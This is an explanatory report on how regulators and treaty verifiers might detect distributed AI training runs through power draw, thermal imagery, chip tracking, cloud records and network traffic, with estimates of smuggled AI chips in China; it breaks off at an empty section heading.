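# Detecting Distributed AI Training Runs: What Regulators and Treaty Verifiers Can Still See

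## What a distributed training run is and what inspectors look for

A distributed training run trains one AI model on chips at several distant sites connected by ordinary long-distance networks. Developers of the largest models have mostly kept their chips in one building or campus. Rules on AI computing power rely on this concentration because a site that large leaves traces, such as enormous electricity use and the purchase of thousands of chips. Splitting the run across sites weakens some of these traces but not others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, treats this as the strongest sceptical case against the whole approach: if distributed training keeps scaling up, authorities could lose the ability to detect the largest runs physically within a decade. Whether that happens depends on which traces disappear and who is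 looking for them.

### Counting the computation

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that its chips perform. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this estimate to INTELLECT-1, a model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet. Its 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens give 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

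FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The peak figures come from specification sheets, and actual performance can differ substantially.

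An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips reach 30% of that in practice, a thousand of them would complete INTELLECT-1's computation in a little over two days, and a hundred would need more than three weeks. The total number of operations (FLOP) is the same in both cases, but the thousand chips perform ten times as many per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how international AI agreements might work in practice, notes that a rule can set its threshold in either unit. An inspector can roughly estimate FLOP/s by counting the chips in a room. To estimate FLOP, the inspector must also know how long the chips ran, on what job, and whether chips elsewhere were working on the same one.

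### Why the chips usually sit together

In conventional training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different slice of the data. After every step, the groups exchange the corrections they have computed and apply the average, so that all the copies stay identical. Each exchange moves an amount of data proportional to the size of the model. Epoch AI calculates that over a 60-megabit-per-second home internet connection, one update to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take around eight days. The full run needs about 235,000 updates and would take 5,000 years. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, over six thousand times as much.

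There are also practical reasons. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that technicians can maintain all the hardware in one place, and that chips that share memory handle breakdowns better.

Limits on electricity supply, however, encourage developers to split runs across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs well above 100 megawatts, the consumption of about 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much power to a single site. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5, and Google Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) lists other ordinary reasons that appeal to Google: a developer can use idle chips in any location, older chips can work alongside newer ones, and a failure at one site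 need not stop the rest. Google's engineers trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Because a developer may have such reasons, a split run does not by itself show that anyone is evading a rule.

### Low-communication training, step by step

Distributed training can work over long distances by using methods in which the sites communicate rarely. The best known is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Below, a node means one self-contained group of chips at one site.

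1. Every node receives the same starting copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, often several hundred.
3. Each node compares the parameters it now has with the ones it started from, compresses the difference and sends it off.
4. A central server, or the nodes between them, average these differences and use the average to update the shared model.
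5. Every node receives the updated model in place of its own copy and goes back to step 2.

Steps 3 to 5 make up a synchronisation. If θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies that M nodes hold at the end, the averaged difference is Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_M)]. The update in step 4 subtracts Δ and also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds (engineers call this momentum), which gave better models than plain averaging.

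*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method by training a 150-million-parameter model on eight nodes that synchronised every 500 steps. The model scored 15.02 on perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. A conventional run with the same data and the same amount of computing, synchronising at every step, scored 15.30. The distributed run did slightly better with one five-hundredth of the communication, though the largest model in these tests had only 400 million parameters. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

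The number of nodes is a bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates, from measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025), that going from one node to eight wastes as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 nodes implies that a distributed run would need about six times the FLOP of a centralised run to reach the same quality. This helps inspectors, because a developer who reduces network traffic this way needs more chips and electricity, and both leave traces.

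Engineers have since made the messages smaller as well as less frequent. Nodes can round each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of the previously standard 32, or send only the largest changes and hold the rest for a later round. The original DiLoCo sends its whole update in one burst, while a later version splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which lowers peak traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind Google's four-region run, describes a method that also removes the need for sites to wait for each other. Every site keeps training while a central synchroniser merges the updates that have arrived once a minimum number of sites has reported. In simulations of eight data centres, this needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. It also gives anyone monitoring the network less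 of a shared pattern in the sites' traffic to look for.

Some designs depart from step 1. *Agora* (2026) split the layers of Pluralis-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, among the participating machines, which had to send each other intermediate results over the internet, again in compressed form.

The terminology is not settled. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for runs in which one organisation coordinates many sites, and "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes the hardware and nobody is in charge. The distinction matters when a government wants someone to hold responsible, but less for detection, since both kinds rely on the same methods, so "distributed run" here covers both. A permissionless network is a distributed run that strangers may join with their own hardware, without approval. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "node"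 for a single computer inside a data centre, which is not the sense used here.

### Four signatures

A signature is a trace of computing that outsiders can observe. Inspectors can look for signatures in power and heat, chip purchases, cloud records and network traffic, and a different party holds the evidence for each.

Chips turn the electricity they draw into heat, which the building must remove. The utility's meters record the load, and a satellite may detect the cooling equipment or the heat itself. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts. Splitting a run divides the load among sites that each attract less notice, though it does not reduce the total. Below a certain size, a computing site looks much like any other commercial building.

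Chip purchases are a more reliable sign, because a split run needs at least as many chips as a centralised one, and usually more. Only a few companies design and make these chips, and sellers, shippers and banks all have records of where they went. Even outsiders can estimate the totals. Epoch AI does so for worldwide sales using company reports and press coverage, mostly to within a factor of about 1.5. Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should track the chips rather than the data centres. Tracking is weakest for chips that have already dropped out of the records or never entered them.

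Cloud records exist only where the developer rents its chips. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect customers' names and payment details, the hardware they order, the hours it runs, its power use and the traffic between machines. The billing hours are hard to falsify, even for a customer who gives a false name. From such data a provider can probably recognise a large training job and estimate its FLOP without reading the customer's code. But each provider sees only the work done on its own machines, so if a developer divides a run among several providers, none of them sees all of it. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines compute structuring, the practice of splitting or altering jobs so that each escapes regulation.

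Network traffic differs from the other signatures because distributing a run creates it. In a conventional cluster, the heavy exchange between chips stays on cables inside the building, where nobody outside can see it, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe. A distributed run synchronises over long-distance lines, where internet providers and perhaps intelligence agencies can see the traffic. They will not see much, because encryption leaves only the volume and routing to analyse, as Rahman notes, and low-communication training is designed to keep the volume down.

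### A site, a training job, a larger run

None of these signatures is itself a violation. An inspector has to establish whether there is a computing site, whether it is training AI, and whether it is part of a particular larger run. The last two steps, called attribution, are harder than finding the site. Evidence that settles one question may be useless for the next. For instance, a utility can tell from a steady load of 10 megawatts that something large is running, but cryptocurrency mines, chemical plants and paper mills also draw power around the clock.

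Suppose a regulator notices a warehouse that draws half a megawatt day and night. Inspectors find 400 H100s inside, and the owner agrees that they are training a language model and produces the records. At 30% of peak speed for a hundred days, 400 chips perform about 10^24 FLOP. If the law requires a report only for runs of at least 10^25 FLOP, the owner appears to have no duty to report. But if thirty-nine other warehouses are training the same model, the whole run uses about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest downloadable models. The first warehouse would have the same power draw and chip count either way. Encrypted data leaves the building at intervals, but it could be either updates to a shared model or backups.

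Rahman doubts that a regulator who had found such a node could always prove the connection. Rahman's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. In its post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI concedes that the holder of a single discovered node could simply deny doing anything prohibited. It is more hopeful about inspections of the site, which may turn up evidence linking the node to the others. That seems right, but proving the link would then depend on what the inspectors are allowed to examine.

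### The regulator and the treaty verifier

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) notes that governments can require companies to keep records and punish those that break the rules. A domestic regulator with subpoena power can get the warehouse's electricity bills from the utility, its invoices from the chip seller and its rental history from any cloud company in the country. The owner risks prosecution for lying about the other thirty-nine sites, as do staff who help.

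A treaty verifier is another government, or an international body, checking on a state that may be hiding something and may control the utility, the courts and the police. Of the methods that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the verifier can use satellites without anyone's consent, but needs access to the airspace to use aircraft and the utility's cooperation to get power records. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add on-site inspections and documents from the suppliers of data-centre equipment, but expect difficulty with well-hidden sites and with training spread over many small clusters. The verifier's task is also harder than that of a regulator, who mostly asks what a known company did with known chips. The verifier must also rule out undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that their holder has not reported to the authority entitled to know about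 them.

The verifier has a chance because the other side usually wants to stay in the agreement. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", who gains from cheating but will cheat only while still able to look compliant. A good chance of detection may be enough against such an adversary. Russia similarly accepted American inspections of its missiles in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

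The same tool can be much more useful to regulators than to treaty verifiers. Rahman rates whistleblower reward programmes as highly effective against private groups but of low effectiveness against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders at another government's sites. The rating for a chip registry that also verifies each chip's location falls less, from high to medium. The rating for monitoring internet traffic is very low against both.

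## Finding computing sites by their power draw and heat

An H100 draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts. Whether anyone notices the site depends a good deal on how many ordinary buildings have similar outdoor equipment and electricity bills.

### From cooling towers to a shipping container

Koopmanschap and Barten look at sites of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents.

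A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is fairly easy to find because of its cooling. Operators at this scale install arrays of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be small, about 2,000 square metres, or the size of a supermarket. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers next to such a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look.

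The same site is harder to pick out of a utility's records because many other facilities draw similar loads. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts (a 70% confidence interval). They thought this was probably too low, since their data lacked many Chinese sites and companies' private facilities. The AI building boom must have raised the number since then. US government statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and smelters, chip factories and large hospital campuses also run day and night. A government could still investigate every steady 10-megawatt load on its territory, since the number is finite, though this would take work.

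At 1,000 H100-equivalents the load is about 1 megawatt, and manufacturers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices have them too. Central chillers serve only 3% of US commercial buildings, but those buildings account for 19% of commercial floorspace, so a chiller on a mid-sized building attracts no attention. Pilz and Heim give no count of data centres above 1 megawatt, but their counts for those above 10 megawatts and above 0.1 megawatts put the number between about 1,300 and 30,000. Cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges also have steady loads of this size.

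A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container and draw about 100 kilowatts. The container needs two to six cooling units, whose outdoor parts look like the packaged air conditioners that 43% of US commercial buildings have. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more power than this, counting only buildings that their owners call data centres. A utility would have an even harder time picking out the site, because the United States alone has millions of mid-sized commercial customers among whom a 100-kilowatt load would not stand out. A site a hundred times smaller therefore has perhaps a thousand times as many look-alikes.

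Some evidence of where detection fails comes from a classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for identifying data centres from satellite surveillance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. The four it missed had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster. If those were the only sites below 10 megawatts, the sample had none between 3.2 and 10, so the classifier's real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

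A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, scanning a million buildings would give inspectors a thousand wrong addresses to visit.

### What the largest public catalogue contains

Epoch AI has been cataloguing AI data centres from public evidence since November 2025. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes the catalogue at launch, when it had 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The catalogue now has 96 sites, and Epoch AI puts their combined IT power (the power for computing equipment alone) at 15.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of deployed capacity worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Estimated coverage tripled in about a year using commercial photographs and public documents, which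 is encouraging for anyone hoping to monitor large sites.

Analysts recognise a site by three features in combination: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then work from the cooling to the chips. The number and size of the fans give the heat that each cooling unit can remove, and

IT power = (capacity per unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead,

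where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing the IT power by the consumption of the likeliest chip, servers included, gives the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. That almost exactly matched a permit. Where they could check against some other estimate, the model's answers ranged from 77% to 118% of it.

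Finding the site is less systematic. Many entries began with news reports, company announcements, other databases or social media posts. For example, a newspaper first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. Epoch's analysts then searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Companies that build openly leave many such clues, but a state hiding a site would publish no permits and announce nothing. The 46% is therefore a poor guide to how much of a secret programme the same method would find.

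The catalogue is also incomplete. It mostly covers the United States and sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch AI warns that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. The cooling model also doesn't work for some large buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Even when analysts know a site's size, they may not know who rents it or for what.

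The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used a similar threshold. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, since smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. Its case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis found that company announcements did not always match the satellite images, so verifiers have good reason to buy images themselves. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of France once would cost around $8 million, though the cheapest images may not be sharp enough to count fans.

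### What thermal images add

A thermal image can show whether a site's chillers are running, while an ordinary photograph shows only that they are installed. In December 2025 the British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Working chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out by their heat, and SatVu says the image makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. Verifiers could use such images to check that a state had switched off a declared data centre, or to notice that a supposedly empty hall had started operating.

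Older thermal satellites such as Landsat-8 have pixels 100 metres across (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). The 2,000-square-metre building of a 10-megawatt site would fill only a fifth of one pixel. With 3.5-metre pixels, the same building would cover about 160 of them, enough to tell one bank of chillers from another. A shipping container would still cover only two or three.

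The Rockdale example also shows the method's limits. A bitcoin mine and an AI data centre both turn electricity into heat, and nothing in the image distinguishes them. Rockdale is an easy demonstration for SatVu, which sells these images, because the site is large and its location is well known. Imaging it does not show that a satellite could find an unknown site of a few megawatts among warm factory roofs.

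### How many megawatts a run needs

The size of site that a given amount of training compute implies depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it completes about 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days and 5.1 × 10^22 in 740 days. Dividing the size of the run by these figures gives the number of chips, at a kilowatt each:

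| Training compute | Over 100 days | Over 740 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 146 chips, 0.15 MW | 20 chips, 0.02 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,460 chips, 1.5 MW | 198 chips, 0.2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 14,600 chips, 14.6 MW | 1,980 chips, 2 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 146,000 chips, 146 MW | 19,800 chips, 19.8 MW |

These figures are rounded, and all of them would be about 2.7 times as high with 16-bit arithmetic at 30% of peak speed. One kilowatt per chip is a reasonable estimate, since four of the largest sites that Epoch AI lists have between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, before cooling.

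A run of 10^25 FLOP stays below 10 megawatts at either pace. Spread over two years, it needs only about 200 chips and 0.2 megawatts, which would fit in two shipping containers. Its power draw and heat would not reveal it even if every chip were in the same room, so the developer has no need to distribute it. The run would require a 10-megawatt site only if the developer had to finish it in about 15 days. However, a model trained over two years would be two years behind by the time it was ready, and an employee would have two years to report the run.

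Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four cap training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Satellite photographs could help enforce the 10^27 cap against a run at a single site, since even a slow run of that size needs about 20 megawatts. They would be close to useless for enforcing the two lower caps. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, their usefulness would depend on how long the developer is willing to train.

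### Dividing 100 megawatts

A training run that uses 100,000 chips and draws 100 megawatts completes about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. It is easy to find if all the chips are at one site. If they are split evenly among 10 sites, each site has 10,000 chips and draws 10 megawatts. A satellite search could still find sites of that size, at least if the operators don't try to hide them. With 100 sites, each draws 1 megawatt and has chillers like those of a hotel. With 6,250 sites, each has 16 chips and draws 16 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen households.

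Splitting the run wastes some of the computation, though. On the trend that Epoch AI extrapolated, the developer would need about 1.6 times the computation with 10 sites, 2.5 times with 100 and 5.5 times with 6,250. To train an equally good model in the same 100 days, the sites would have to grow accordingly:

| Sites | Load per site, ignoring waste | Load per site, allowing for waste | Total load, allowing for waste |
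|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 MW | 16 MW | 160 MW |
| 100 | 1 MW | 2.5 MW | 250 MW |
| 6,250 | 16 kW | 88 kW | 550 MW |

The extrapolation goes far beyond anything engineers have tested, and better methods could reduce the waste. Even if it is correct, detecting sites by their power draw would still not work, because the larger sites would remain in a size range where many other facilities look similar. The larger total is more likely to show up in chip purchases, which is one reason to track chips instead of buildings.

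More sites give inspectors more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the probability of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 6,250 sites, a 0.1% chance for each would make finding at least one almost certain. But inspectors may not have even a 0.1% chance of finding a 16-kilowatt site by its power draw and heat, and a successful raid would turn up only 16 chips without showing where the rest are.

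### Whether the load looks like training

Once inspectors know about a site, its electricity use may reveal what the chips are doing. Utility analysts looking for computing usually search for a load that stays flat day and night, and have caught hidden cryptocurrency mines partly in this way. Training also looks flat on a meter that averages over minutes or hours, but its power draw can swing widely over seconds, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for smoothing these swings, gives the example of a job on 50,000 chips that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

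*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) puts the power swings from training at tens of megawatts, repeating every 1 to 20 seconds. Inference, or answering users' requests, may involve smaller groups of chips working in step, so its swings are smaller. In principle, a fast enough meter can therefore distinguish training from inference.

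Dominion, the utility that serves Northern Virginia's data centres, found a cycle of about 0.40 hertz (one every 2.5 seconds) in a year of high-speed grid recordings. Engineers first took it for a stability problem, then realised that it came from the computing workload (Cheerla, 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*). Such measurements are scarce. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found evidence for 33 pairings of a load model with a type of grid behaviour, but for 25 of them the evidence included no electrical measurements.

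The most direct test for treaty purposes comes from Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They imagined a verifier who attaches a tamper-evident meter to a data centre's power supply and wants to know whether a site that claims to run inference is secretly training. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips heat up or fail, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy instead. It works as follows:

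1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands out from the typical level. This contrast, L, is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the frame's median.
3. Find the path through the frames with the highest score V = (sum of L along the path − total jumps in frequency) ÷ 36, counting a jump of one frequency step (0.0625 hertz) as 1.
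4. Report training if V exceeds a threshold, set so that only 1% of recordings without the hidden run trigger it.

A real rhythm drifts gradually, so a path can follow it without many penalized jumps, which is not true of random fluctuations. In simulations, the tracker detected at least 96% of runs whose operators were not hiding, while detection by a fixed-frequency test fell from 98% to 23% once the rhythm drifted by 0.4 hertz. The verifier needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection dropped to 33% with one reading a second, and a utility's hourly or monthly readings are too infrequent to use.

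At a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from a whole day and allowed one false alarm per thousand site-days. Against the most effective of the eight disguises they tried, the combined test still caught 87% of runs within a day. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

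All the power traces in this study are synthetic. The training part follows a model that Ko and Zhu (2025) present in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* but could not check quantitatively, because companies keep site-wide measurements private. The study's researchers created the inference part themselves. They acknowledge that the tracker detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and that large batches of inference can have a similar rhythm. If the site is allowed to run small training jobs, the tracker will detect those too, but an inspector can't use it to determine how big they are.

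Grid operators are trying to get rid of the power swings that a verifier would want to measure. Southern Company, a US utility, limits large customers to fluctuations of 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, according to Cheerla. The *EasyRider* design uses batteries and filters in each rack so that the load on the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds instead of dropping suddenly. A site operator may install such batteries without intending to deceive anyone. To measure the swings, the verifier would have to put the meter between the battery and the chips, which is fairly easy if the battery is in the yard but much more intrusive if it is inside the rack.

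Measurements close to the chip are more convincing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded ten million readings a second. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was that the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step, which does not happen during inference. They tested only one chip, however, and an inspector would need permission to enter the building and attach the probe.

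Low-communication training probably wouldn't defeat these methods at a fairly large site. The chips within each node still work in step between synchronisations, so the fast rhythm should remain, and the parameter updates that Gargiulo and Kulp detected would continue. A site that took one step a second and synchronised every 500 steps might also pause about every eight minutes, unless it kept computing while it sent its update. Kimpson and colleagues exclude runs that give up synchronous steps altogether, but DiLoCo gives them up only between sites. Neither team measured a low-communication run, so these conclusions are inferred from how such training works.

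Very small nodes may be harder to detect this way, because the deep swing in power draw comes from many chips waiting for one another. Kimpson and colleagues measured a regular variation of only a few watts in about 370 on a single older Nvidia chip. A node of 16 chips with fast connections might show little more than that on the building's meter.

Power draw is also weak evidence of whether two sites belong to the same run. Each site's draw rises and falls on its own schedule, and swings that are out of step partly cancel on the grid. If 100 equal sites vary independently, their combined swing is only about a tenth of what it would be if they moved together. As Kryś and colleagues note, the sites don't have to pause for synchronisation at the same time. An inspector with perfect power records from two sites could therefore find no pattern linking them.

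### Deliberate concealment

The detectable sizes given so far assume that the operator is not hiding the site. Electricity generated on site does not appear in the utility's records, and chips housed in an ordinary factory building are harder to identify in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers could not fully rule out hidden sites even of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but expect that a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

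Teague and colleagues studied a hypothetical site of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. For comparison, the underwater module that opened off Shanghai in May 2026 was running at 2.3 megawatts. In open coastal water, the current would usually carry the heat away before it warmed the surface enough for satellites to detect. Microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometres, inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so verifiers would then have to use sonar to identify the source.

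A verifier would have a better chance of finding an undersea site during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. Few shipyards can make the capsules. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues consider a mine or a disguised industrial building a more likely hiding place, since trucks can deliver the equipment and technicians can walk in to fix it. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction looks like any other building work.

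## Smuggled chips, consumer graphics cards and other untracked hardware

Someone has to buy the chips even for a site too small to attract attention. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, roughly what the AI developer xAI owned. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs about 14,600 H100s, or 2% of the median estimate.

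These chips are hidden from American authorities, but not necessarily from Chinese ones. Selling them is legal inside China, and a Chinese government that joined a treaty could find and declare many of them. The estimate therefore shows how much hardware can get past export controls, which may be quite different from the amount of undeclared compute under a future agreement.

### How Epoch AI built the estimate

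Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of these two points.

On the supply side, its analysts used indictments and press investigations to list twelve cases of alleged chip diversion, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student with six chips, while the two largest make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. In one of these, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

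The analysts then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Megaspeed, they allowed for anything from none to all of the missing 50,000. They then scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about 25% of smuggling has been detected. A rough calculation takes the middle of the range for each of the two big cases, which brings the total down to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, 153,000 remain, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws the uncertain values at random many times, has a median of 530,000.

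Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). In the rough calculation, a detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's main text uses a range of 10% to 80%, although a note puts the upper end at 60%. Its analysts acknowledge that they can't confidently choose between such rates based on the evidence.

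The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers, that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that 82% of smuggled chips passed through them. The median result is 700,000 for the two years together. The dealers advertise, so reporters can count them, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 in July 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

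The final figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the supply end. It is still closer to the dealer estimate, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median. Adding CNAS's estimate for 2024 to the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 gives 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work.

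### What has come to light since

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This figure can't be added to the earlier total, because some of the same chips may already be counted in known cases such as that of Megaspeed, whose data centres are in Malaysia.

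Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a separate Epoch estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 is in China. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally and the median estimate of smuggled chips together make up about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025. The first figure counts chips by location and the second by owner, and they cover different periods, but their similarity makes a much larger smuggled stock somewhat less likely.

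On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to a customer, Megaspeed, whose computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months before installation. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating.

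Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but not how much, so it doesn't change Epoch AI's range. Huang blamed a supply chain in which the chips disappear at "our customers' customers' customer". PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that in a private interview with congressional committees that week, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count. Some of those answers may reflect legal caution, but a regulator should not assume that the manufacturer knows where its chips are.

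### Who owns the other chips

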